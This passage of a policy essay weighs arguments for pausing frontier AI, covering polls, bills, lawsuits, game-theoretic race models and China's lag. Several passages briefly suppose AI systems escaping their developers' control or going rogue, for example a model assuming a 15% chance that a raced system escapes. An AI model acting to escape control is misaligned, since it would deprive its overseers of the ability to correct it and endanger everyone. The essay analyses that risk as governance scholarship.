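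His third reason, that he believes AI can be built safely, is also about desirability, since it answers the main argument for stopping. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for this belief. Amodei does argue that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and test their models. Their choices surely matter, but even the best choices now available might not make the risk small. He also wrote in September that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. Safe development might be possible but still need ten more years of research.

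Amodei adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing this, "we would stop". He thereby concedes that Anthropic, at least, is able to stop. He also implies that stopping could be right even if authoritarian states carried on, so his fear of those states cannot be decisive by itself. His argument depends mostly on his confidence that safe development is possible, yet he names no evidence that would change his mind. A company that profits from its models and now has public shareholders may be slow to accept such evidence.

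Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that he would not. Amodei's remarks about lost medicines also suggest that he would not. But in September Amodei put a full pause at the top of his ladder of agreements with authoritarian governments, which suggests that he doesn't consider a pause undesirable in all circumstances.

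If he would accept a temporary pause that everyone kept, his remaining preference for pacing is a judgment about which method is better. Slower development would give researchers a series of stronger models to learn from and avoid a sudden jump at the end. A pause would give them more time with the models they already have, which he describes as an almost endless source of insight.

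## The case for attempting a halt despite the difficulty

Some people agree with Amodei that a halt would be hard but think governments should attempt one anyway. Their argument starts from the warnings of people building AI. Amodei suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI development ending in disaster, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If the risk is anywhere near that high, even a modest chance of a successful halt would justify a large effort, provided that a failed attempt does little harm.

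The argument also depends on the alternatives being hard. Amodei's own plan requires Congress to pass a law, companies to obey it, and researchers to make superintelligence safe in the year or two they gain. Someone who rejects a halt as unrealistic has to believe that such a plan is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, not just that politicians are more likely to adopt it.

### Whether stopping is easier than regulating

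The AI researcher David Krueger argues that stopping AI is an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level than requiring something like safety tests. By stopping, he means an international treaty to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. He often hears that stopping is too hard, so governments should require tests instead. But a safety test protects people only if developers who cannot pass it have to stop. Krueger sets aside the politics of getting the treaty signed and asks which kind of agreement countries could keep.

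In his view, the main obstacle to any agreement is each government's fear that a rival is secretly building powerful AI. If an agreement lets some development continue, inspectors have to know where all the chips are while factories keep making more. When a shipment disappears, China has to trust America's claim that it was lost. Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. A fixed list of permitted models would help, but such a list is already a kind of halt, and people could still use the permitted models to do AI research or break a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions.

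If new models are allowed too, the two governments must keep agreeing on which ones are safe. No set of tests can yet show that a model won't go rogue, and each side would prefer tests that favour its own models. A country with working data centres could also renounce the agreement and train a stronger model within months, or adapt an existing one within days. Its rivals would have little time to respond except by force, but rebuilding a dismantled chip industry would probably take years, which would leave time to negotiate.

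One reader objected that signing a treaty and obeying it are both political decisions, so Krueger cannot set aside the difficulty of signing and count only the difficulty of compliance. Krueger replied that he imagines a magic wand that lets him choose the policy but not how people behave afterwards. That is a reasonable way to compare how well two treaties would hold, but campaigners also have to get a policy adopted. Their chance of success is the chance that governments adopt the policy multiplied by the chance that it then works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty to stop has a 2% chance of adoption and an 80% chance of working once adopted, or 1.6% overall. Regulation with a 20% chance of adoption would be more likely to succeed unless its chance of working were below 8%. Krueger may well think it is that low, since he suspects that only stopping can make the risk acceptable.

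David Manheim, who proposed an agency like the Food and Drug Administration in the 2023 debate, largely agrees with Krueger but thinks he has started an unnecessary dispute. Countries can deal with fraud, discrimination and liability through their own laws and have little reason to harmonise them. No country's laws can end a race between great powers, so that problem needs a treaty. Manheim also thinks the approaches support one another. Researchers supply measurements and definitions, regulators make companies use them, and treaties give governments a reason not to defect. Auditors who enforce a country's own rules can sometimes also help it carry out a treaty.

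Krueger answered that he had not meant to present stopping and regulation as alternatives. He argued that countries in a race are unlikely to accept regulation strict enough to slow them down much, so stopping probably has to come first. Manheim's reply is more useful for deciding what a government should do next year, because audits and better tests are worth having under either plan. It leaves open whether such measures would ever bring development to a stop.

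### What exactly prevents an agreement?

In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Grace asks why coordinating a pause would be difficult for the people leading AI development. She accepts that an ordinary person would face obstacles. But Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all called AI a huge and imminent danger while apparently giving in to the race. She asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if these four decided on one together. She also asks whether they couldn't work out how to police it and win over the other people they needed, including Xi Jinping, whom she suspects at least one of them could contact. She doubts that the four, who include a world team champion at the negotiation game Diplomacy, are trying as hard as they can.

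Grace offers questions instead of a plan, but they are useful because anyone who calls an agreement impossible has to say which step would fail in order to answer them. The events of September 2026 suggest that the hard step is persuading the other people whose support is needed. All four men supported slower development within days of one another, so agreeing in principle was easy, but Zuckerberg, Huang and Trump opposed a slowdown. Some of those whose support is needed don't want the outcome at all, and no promise that rivals will stop too can satisfy them. The four have also asked only for slower progress, and have still not tried the joint pause that Grace described.

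### Banning research as well as training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an international ban on superintelligence and has drafted a treaty for one. Its most controversial demand is a ban on research into better AI algorithms. *Why a research ban?*, a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, argues that algorithmic discoveries could undermine a halt. A single paper in 2017 described the algorithm that made today's language models practical. A few more such discoveries might let people train a dangerous model on consumer hardware, and any halt would then require harsher enforcement and collapse sooner.

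MIRI concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking, but it expects that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. MIRI would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies, which already pursue anyone who enriches uranium privately.

Barnett's figures from the 2023 debate show how much such a ban could matter. He expected the cost of the $1 billion training run to fall to about $6,000 after ten years. If chips were the only thing that improved, the run would still cost about $60 million. Few groups could spend that much, and inspectors would have a better chance of finding them.

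The 99.9% is a guess, though, and the remaining 0.1% might include some very able researchers. Barnett's objection that sharing better methods is ordinarily free speech also applies to this proposal. MIRI acknowledges the problem and calls the need for a ban very bad news. People who share its view that superintelligence would kill everyone will think the ban is justified anyway, but people who put the risk at 5% may not.

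### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project's plan includes what to do if diplomacy fails. Lifland writes that the best course is for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement to slow down. It would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. In that case, it would go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down. The plan relies on an agreement because America's lead over China is far shorter than the many years Lifland thinks safety will take.

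The option to resume development partly answers Shulman's worry that a unilateral pause would use up the lead too early. But the lead could still shrink during talks. If the United States is nine months ahead and the talks fail after six, it may have only three months left, unless Chinese developers have also slowed down because they had no new American models to copy. A Chinese government that wanted to catch up would have a reason to prolong the talks. Washington could set a deadline, but it might then walk out shortly before a deal. It would also have to judge whether Beijing was determined to race, and officials who had opposed the pause would be tempted to conclude early that it was.

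### What Americans tell pollsters

All these plans need political support, and Americans are uneasy about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with differently worded questions and found more negative than positive views in every one. In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

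The result was much the same in February, before the summer's incidents. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. The questions differ too much for the results to show a trend, but the results give no sign that the attack on Hugging Face changed many minds.

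Neither pollster asked about a halt. Support for one depends heavily on what else people can choose:

- In October 2025 just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety was proven, according to Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025). The institute campaigns for such a pause.
- Quinnipiac University let people choose between four speeds. Only 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, while 47% preferred to slow down, 14% to keep the current pace and 5% to speed up, as El Balad's *استطلاع* reports. The university polled 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, according to 최, in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.
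- In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 16–18 September 2026, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, a more drastic step than a pause at the frontier. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

Advocates and opponents of a pause can therefore both cite the Quinnipiac poll, in which 77% of Americans wanted at least a slowdown but 70% did not choose a pause. AIPI, a think tank that favours AI regulation, reports a similar pattern for data centres in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). In June 2026, support for banning them locally fell from 57% to 38% when pollsters offered safety standards as an alternative.

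Answers about China also depend on the question asked. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to compete with China in AI, but 81% thought safety should come before staying ahead in innovation. In April 2026, voters had to choose in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, and most preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead.

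These polls are good evidence that support for a pause extends beyond the fringe, but weak evidence that one will happen. Many people who dislike AI worry about things a pause might not change. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Existing models could keep replacing workers during a pause. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* notes that voters passed about 33 of some 45 local measures to restrict data centres in November, but mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

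Public opinion also does not bind the people who would have to act. In the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and he still opposes a slowdown. About four in ten people trusted neither party on the subject, so neither can expect to gain much by taking it up. The Chinese government does not answer to American voters. Most adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey supported a pause, but most also expected developers to build superhuman AI.

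### A bill and a lawsuit

Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored two bills that are easy to confuse. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one that would pause construction of new data centres until the country had safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. Companies could still have trained stronger models in existing data centres. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026), and the Democratic senator John Fetterman said he refused to help hand China the lead.

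The second bill, which Sanders introduced in September with Representative Greg Casar, would halt frontier development itself. It covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, calls the "corporate death penalty".

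The bill would start the pause without waiting for China, but it would also direct the government to seek international agreements. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause to be their top priority on the first day. But the bill's sponsors must reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, many Democrats have not backed it, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

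On 12 November, four nonprofits tried a route that does not depend on Congress by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a San Francisco court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and use the executives' warnings as evidence. One plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined in September to endorse Sanders's ban because it wanted "a more measured approach".

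If the nonprofits won, five companies would have to pause while their competitors abroad could carry on. A judge may also be reluctant to settle national AI policy under a state business law. Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A judge could grant either request without stopping all frontier AI development.

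### Is it worth the attempt?

Advocates of a halt sometimes understate how many people would lose from one. The campaign group PauseAI argues in *The Feasibility of a Pause* that it does not face many companies that can lobby or workers who would lose their jobs. That is no longer believable, if it ever was. Anthropic alone has just raised $81 billion from the stock market, and the data-centre industry warned that Sanders's March bill would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. PauseAI also claims that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough for now because China is far behind. If Amodei is right that the lead seldom exceeds six to 12 months, a ban in one country would not be enough for long.

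Advocates can reply that the industry is divided. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, and several company heads want slower development. But people who support slower development may still fight a halt, and the companies would have far more at stake in that fight than they have had so far.

A failed campaign might also discredit milder measures, because opponents could describe every audit as the first step towards a ban. PauseAI instead expects demands for a halt to make other proposals look reasonable. The data-centre poll gives this some support, since many people who would otherwise have backed a ban preferred standards when given the choice, though legislators may behave differently. Still, moderation has not protected anyone from attack so far. Trump called even efforts to slow AI a conspiracy, so while he is president, advocates of milder measures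 have little goodwill to lose.

The hardest objection to answer is that "hard but worth trying" can justify any long shot. A 1% chance of cutting extinction risk by 15 percentage points is worth about 12 million lives on average. A 1 in 100,000 chance is still worth about 12,000, and nobody can reliably tell which of these chances a campaign has. The same reasoning could justify racing to build a safe superintelligence first, since that might also save everyone.

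PauseAI urges people to "try it anyways" unless they doubt the biggest risks or have a better strategy. The second exception means that advocates have to compare a halt with other plans. Krueger and Lifland make this comparison and argue that milder measures cannot make the risk small enough. Their case is therefore stronger than one that appeals only to the size of the stakes, but it depends on a pessimistic view of alignment research that Amodei does not share.

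An advocate should also be able to say what would count as failure. Lifland says he would resume development if talks broke down and China were set on racing. PauseAI tells its supporters not to judge their prospects by short-term results and to be ready for a warning shot, an incident alarming enough to change people's minds. This is reasonable because opinion can shift suddenly. But OpenAI itself called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord that did not slow anyone down.

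## Whether developers are caught in a prisoner's dilemma

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the frontier companies' fear of slowing down alone as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is one matters because different incentive structures call for different remedies.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Restraint therefore needs enforcement, because each side gains by breaking a promise even when it is certain the other will keep theirs. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only from distrust, so restraint depends on trust. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but who each settle for a rabbit if they doubt their partner. Racing can also be a mistake, if even a selfish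 side would do better to hold back against a rival that races.

### One race with three sets of payoffs

In an example with invented numbers, two sides each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning the race safely is worth 100 to a side, while losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 60. If only one races, its expected payoff is 100 multiplied by the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the other side gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each side's expected payoff is 50 multiplied by the probability of avoiding catastrophe, which is lower than when one side races alone because both are hurrying.

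The table gives one side's payoffs. At low risk, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if one side races and 20% if both do. At high risk, those chances are 50% and 80%.

| What happens | Low risk | High risk | High risk, but the loser gets something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only we race | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Only they race | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Both race | 40 | 10 | 13 |

When the risk is low, developers face a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side holds back, a developer gets 90 by racing and 60 by holding back. If the other side races, the developer gets 40 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for each side in both cases, so both race and get 40, when both could have had 60 by holding back.

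Developers have less reason to break mutual restraint as the danger grows. A lone racer's payoff falls to 60 when its risk of causing a catastrophe reaches 40%, and above that risk it does better by keeping the agreement. The game is then a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a side that stopped while the other raced would get 0 instead of 10.

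We can also work out how much trust the stag hunt needs. If q is the chance that they hold back, holding back is better for us when

60q > 50q + 10(1 − q),

which is true when q is above 50%. A bare promise may not raise q by much. Even a side that meant to race would like its rival to hold back, since it would then get 50 instead of 10, so it has every reason to make the same promise.

In the last column, the loser's payoff is 30 multiplied by the chance of survival, perhaps because the winner's medicines and inventions spread. If only they race, we get half of 30, or 15. If both race, each side wins half the time, so the average prize is 65, and a 20% chance of survival reduces it to 13. Holding back is now better for us whether they hold back (60 against 50) or race (15 against 13), so racing would be a mistake for either side. Game theorists call this game Harmony.

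The 40% threshold depends on the invented payoffs. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, derives a general rule. If winning is better than mutual restraint by W, and catastrophe is worse than mutual restraint by D, the temptation to race disappears once the risk of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D). In the example, W is 40 and D is 60. If D were nine times W, the threshold would be only 10%, and if it were 99 times W, 1%. The harm from losing to a rival doesn't appear in the formula because the rule assumes the rival is holding back. Fear of losing instead increases the trust each side needs in the other in a stag hunt.

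Neither trust nor enforcement would help in a Deadlock, where both sides would rather race together than hold back together. This would be the case at low risk if mutual restraint were worth only 30 to each side, because racing together would be worth 40 to each. A government that thinks AI is fairly safe and its benefits urgent may see the situation this way, and it would have no reason to sign a treaty even if every other country were sure to obey it.

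### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

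A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses the safety level

s = μ / (e × n),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster likelier. A higher μ makes it less likely, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less.

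The surprising result concerns information. When μ is 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own safety to stay ahead. Teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

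This seems to count against placing outside evaluators inside every company, as Amodei wants. But the teams in this model choose once and can't respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two profit-seeking firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

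If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. In a middle range, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable, much as in a stag hunt. If the risk is high, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so all-out racing is no longer stable. The middle range runs from a disaster rate of (1 − g)(α − β) to one of (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. With α at 2 and β at 1, keeping pace becomes stable at a disaster rate of 0.5 if safety research moves at half of top speed, but at 0.1 if it moves at nine-tenths.

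Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If firms can hide new AI models, a firm that breaks an agreement can build a lead before its rival reacts, and in the middle range restraint survives only if that delay is short. The two papers are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. A company is tempted to cut corners when it knows how close its rival is, but it can keep an agreement if it knows whether the rival is keeping it too. Evaluators would therefore help by reporting on companies' conduct while revealing little about their capabilities.

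### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race imply that racing is extremely dangerous for the racer. These beliefs are that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack American data centres before the system was finished. A system able to defeat a great power could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. The few people in charge of the system would also be well placed to overthrow American democracy.

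They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will. They therefore think an agreement could last even if inspections were far from perfect.

The 11% depends on assuming that restraint is five times as good as a solo victory, which a supporter of racing would dispute. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing makes sense. If the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. But an agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would reverse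 that decision, even if the United States didn't care about anyone else's survival.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a related argument. Nobody came to rule the world by getting electricity or cars first, because other countries soon had them too. AI would be different only if it improved itself so fast that a lead of a few months became overwhelming, but then developers would have no time to correct its faults between versions. The conditions that let a winner take everything would therefore also make AI most dangerous. This makes the low-risk column of the payoff table less plausible, since it combines a winner who takes everything with a 10% risk.

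### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

Recent models agree that greater danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something milder, but they disagree about how far this helps once a race has begun. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, let two countries choose between steady and accelerated development of AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important work. The first country to build it gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

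(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, the left-hand side is 24, so mutual restraint is stable when the shared harm c is above 24. But mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is, because a country whose rival has accelerated will suffer c whether or not it accelerates too.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that the shared risk of catastrophe doesn't deter competitors once a race is under way. Because the catastrophe would strike leader and follower alike, it cancels out when a competitor compares moving first with moving second. Over a range of conditions that Tan calls the "suicide region", competitors therefore rush to deploy systems that they expect to do them more harm than good. The region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

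This holds only if a competitor's own choice hardly affects the chance of catastrophe. In the last column of the payoff table, we stay out of their race because joining would raise the risk from 50% to 80%. If joining left the risk at 50%, we would get 32.5 by racing and 15 by staying out. We would race as long as the risk after joining was below about 77%. A small follower is more likely than the leader to have little effect on the risk. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, and only a few brief delays have followed the attack on Hugging Face.

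*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by allowing for catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. It assumes a system built in a race has a 15% chance of escaping control. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, its formulas make a mutual pause stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad, each state should pause whatever the other does. These figures assume the states have a fairly clear idea of what building superintelligence would take. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, but anyone can rework the formulas with other numbers.

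When one state is ahead, the two states' best choices may differ. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike, and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. By the same formulas, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard should race, because cutting corners gives it its only good chance of winning. Reassuring the laggard would not help, since it would race even if it fully trusted the leader to pause.

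### People racing does not prove that racing pays

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that companies' enormous spending to build AI quickly doesn't show that speed is in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess doesn't make the event a chess tournament, and their strategy is badly mistaken.

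In her main analogy, several cities are each racing to haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies haul in theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or hostile soldiers. A citizen who sees other cities hauling horses learns nothing about what is inside, and has no reason yet to want the biggest one in the town square.

The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination, since their rivals' incentives supposedly make those rivals impossible to persuade. Grace points out that both justifications require racing to be in the developers' interest, not just that developers are racing. In an earlier essay for Time, in 2023, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he expects to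 do so more carefully than Bob, another person in the crowd, would.

Companies' behaviour is still some evidence about their incentives, since they know their own business and seldom spend billions for no reason. It is better evidence about revenue than about catastrophe, which nobody has experienced. People in a race may also respond more to their rivals than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

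People were no more cautious when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more often when they were behind. The researchers had not planned these last analyses in advance, and a game between volunteers is very different from a decision in a boardroom. But the result fits Grace's suspicion that people can race hard without having worked out whether it is in their interest.

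### What the simple models leave out

A table with two sides and one decision omits several things, and they don't all point the same way.

Trust is harder with many players. In the stag hunt above, a company needed better than even odds that its rival would hold back. Suppose the company has several rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep to the agreement, and any one of them could spoil it. The chance that all of them keep to it is 59% with five rivals but only 48% with seven.

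Repeated play makes restraint easier to sustain because countries can threaten to retaliate. In the many-round version of Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries accelerate permanently once either does. With the earlier temptation of 24 and a shared loss of 15, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Over many rounds, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 15/24, or about 63%, assuming speed doesn't affect what the countries earn before AGI arrives. A country that cheats benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before the other reacts, but it brings on the full danger of a permanent race. The threat therefore deters less as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to reach an agreement early.

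Side payments can change the game. Tan suggests that winners should share the prize, alongside legal liability for unsafe systems. If the winner had to hand over half, a lone racer in the low-risk column and the side that held back would each get 45. Two racers would still average 40 each. Holding back would then be best whatever the other side did, even at low risk. But a country with a decisive military advantage could refuse to pay, so this works better between companies under one government than between great powers.

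Leaders may also gain privately from a race that is bad for everyone they lead. Grace wrote in Time that it may hardly matter to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. If a chief executive values winning at 130 instead of 100, racing alone at high risk is worth 65 to her, and she is again tempted to break a mutual pause. In the discussion below *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, one reader added that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age. The post's author thought that company heads might well take this into account, but that government officials mostly did not. Politicians have other private reasons to hurry. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party is also playing a game to stay in office, which favours short-term decisions.

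### When only one side thinks the race suicidal

Most of these models also assume that both sides agree about the risk. Suppose a cautious country believes the high-risk numbers, a confident one believes the low-risk numbers, and the loser gets nothing. The confident country expects to do better by racing, whatever the other does. The cautious country knows this, so it expects to get 0 by holding back and 10 by racing. It therefore joins a race that it thinks is 80% likely to end in catastrophe. More warnings would not change its decision, because it already believes them. If losing were less bad for it, it might stay out, but the confident country would still race alone.

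Both countries could still benefit from an enforceable agreement. Mutual restraint is worth 60 to each, while the confident country expects 40 from a race between them and the cautious one expects 10. They can therefore negotiate without first agreeing about the danger, but they need some way to stop the confident country from cheating, since it would still be tempted to.

Overconfidence about winning could prevent even that. If the confident country gives itself an 80% chance of victory, it values the race at 64 and has no reason to sign. Such misjudgments are likely with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about the balance of power, and each may think its own chances are good.

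A race can continue even if both countries believe the high-risk numbers, because each will race if it thinks the other probably doesn't believe them.

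## What China would do if the United States slowed down

American officials and company heads often cite China as the reason they cannot stop. They tend to treat two questions as one: what Chinese developers would do if the United States slowed down alone, and whether China would join an agreement that bound both countries. The answers may well differ, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a 2026 dialogue by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, satirises the confusion between a negotiated pause and a unilateral one. A supporter of a pause proposes that America negotiate one with China, with terms each side could check and enforce. The opponent replies that China would race ahead while America paused unilaterally. The supporter asks whether the real worry is that China would refuse, that it would cheat, or that people would lose the benefits of AI, but the opponent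 keeps returning to a unilateral pause, which the supporter never proposed.

Supporters of a pause say that almost nobody wants the United States to pause alone, and they quote PauseAI, Yudkowsky and Krueger, who all want China to stop too. This is slightly overstated, because the Sanders–Casar bill would start a pause in the United States before any treaty, and Lifland would have the United States pause first and negotiate afterwards. The objection that China would keep going applies to both of those plans, but not to a treaty under which the United States stops only if China does.

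The serious worry about a treaty is that China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat in secret, and Alexander's supporter concedes that either could happen. If the United States slowed down alone, there would also be a serious risk that China could overtake it. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

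### How far behind Chinese developers are

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It put China 6–7 months behind the United States, and 13–14 months behind if Chinese developers could no longer learn from American work.

The shorter figure comes mainly from the research group Epoch AI, which compares models' scores on an index of many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch dates each model by its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analyst would therefore add about two months, for an American lead of roughly nine months.

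The longer figure starts from compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give America a lead of about 13 months. The institute then estimated that Chinese labs shorten the lead by about 6.5 months through distillation, which means training on American models' answers. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch observes.

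ChinaTalk suspects that fast-following as a whole is worth slightly more than 6.5 months. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same training data much more cheaply and use research ideas that others have paid to test. The newsletter acknowledges that evidence is scarce, but Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reached a similar view. He estimates that the gap between American and Chinese AI could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

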